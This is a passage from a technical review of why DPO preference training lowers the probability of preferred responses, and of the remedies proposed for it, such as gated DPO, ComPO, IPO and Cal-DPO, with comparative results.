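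The last row shows Razin and colleagues' objection. A DPO step also pushes C up, which changes the other scores by −cπ(y) and exactly cancels the boost to A. Squeezing therefore can't cause displacement for one-token answers with a fixed hidden embedding. In longer responses the cancellation is incomplete, because the upward and downward pushes apply in different contexts after the first token where the responses differ. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their simple case.

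Their experiments do show probability concentrating on the model's most likely tokens. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including rewordings of the preferred one. All of these lost probability during DPO. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the model became more confident in its top tokens, which often differed from those in the preferred response. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern on programming data, even when supervised fine-tuning came first.

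Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops this framework, extends it to a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and proposes a way to identify harmful tokens before each update. GRPO samples new responses at each step, so they are at least fairly likely under the current policy, which should weaken squeezing. Yan and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring DPO pairs sampled from the policy. In their small network, displacement was mild when both responses started at a probability of 0.12.

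### When displacement is harmless

Preferred responses can lose probability even when DPO reaches exactly the right policy. In the earlier example, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. If both responses in each pair are drawn from the reference policy, the preferred response has reward 0 in 35% of pairs, reward 1 in 34% and reward 2 in 30%. Moving from the reference policy to π\* changes the log-probabilities of the three responses by −1.03, −0.03 and +0.97, so the average change over preferred responses is −0.08. At β = 0.1, the average is −8.9, although π\* produces the best response more than 99.9% of the time. The average falls because π\* correctly gives very little probability to mediocre responses, including those that won comparisons against worse ones.

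*MaPPO* (2025) attributes a related argument to later work by Rafailov and colleagues. If preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference policy's output, which supervised fine-tuning on those responses aims for, then their average log-probability changes by −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This change is negative whenever the trained policy π differs from the reference policy π_ref, so any training that changes the policy lowers the average.

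The harm therefore depends on which responses gain probability, and the size of the fall is a poor measure of it. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well and many answers are acceptable. In mathematics, only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. In the refusal experiment, the lost probability went to responses that complied with the request.

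This can also happen when a model describes an image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that the preferred and dispreferred descriptions share many correct words, and that lowering the probability of those words shifts probability towards phrases that are common in text but don't match the image, which adds to hallucination.

### Remedies and the causes they address

Filtering by CHES score removes the pairs whose gradients conflict, but it can discard most of a dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) instead introduces ComPO, a method that tries to learn from difficult pairs without differentiating a loss on them. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It combines these yes-or-no results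 into an update.

For one pair and small changes, the successful directions average out to g_w/‖g_w‖ − g_l/‖g_l‖, ignoring a further step that keeps the update sparse. To first order, a step in this direction never lowers the probability of the preferred response or raises that of the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues proposed the same normalised direction as a fix for entanglement. The drawback is that few random changes succeed when the gradients are similar. Only about 7% succeed at a cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with 25% for perpendicular gradients. ComPO selects its difficult pairs by how close the two responses' log-probabilities are, not by how similar their embeddings are, so it may miss some of the pairs that cause displacement.

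Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response can stop its probability from falling, whatever the cause of the conflict. With weight λ, the loss adds λ‖g_w‖² to the rate at which the response's log-probability changes, so a large enough λ always makes that rate positive. But it raises the probability of every preferred response, including mediocre ones that π\* would make less likely.

Other methods weaken the downward push. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the dispreferred response's log-ratio to the reference policy by a gate

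g = σ(50(s − 0.1))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05, so it mainly weakens the push on responses that are already unlikely, where squeezing is strongest. ACPO also scales down the dispreferred term, but only once the implicit reward gap exceeds a target that grows with the length of the responses.

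Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, using pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Extended fine-tuning is Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which first trains the model on both responses so that the dispreferred one is less unlikely when DPO begins. Cal-DPO pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the dispreferred response on all pairs. The figures are changes in log-probability:

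| Method | Gap between responses | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gating stops the decline in the preferred responses' probability, but IPO reaches the same gap between preferred and rejected responses with only a small decline, and Cal-DPO does almost as well as gating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far training separates the pair, which the DPO loss on hard labels never does. A smaller gap isn't sufficient, since extended fine-tuning also has one and leaves the preferred responses no more probable. Ren and Sutherland still found that extended fine-tuning improved the generated text.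 After four epochs of DPO, responses from the model with extended fine-tuning beat those from the standard procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

Gating also breaks DPO's equivalence with RLHF. The partition function cancels in DPO's derivation only because both implicit rewards have the same weight. If one of them is multiplied by a gate g, the term (1 − g)β log Z(x) remains, and the loss no longer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the labels. DPO-Positive has the same problem whenever its extra term is active. SquaredPO, by Pipano and colleagues, instead changes the penalty and derives its loss from the new penalty.

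*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to downward updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. It changes the optimiser instead, using one designed to avoid such directions.

Fixing displacement does not necessarily improve a model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which studies DPO with a supervised term, cites work by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.
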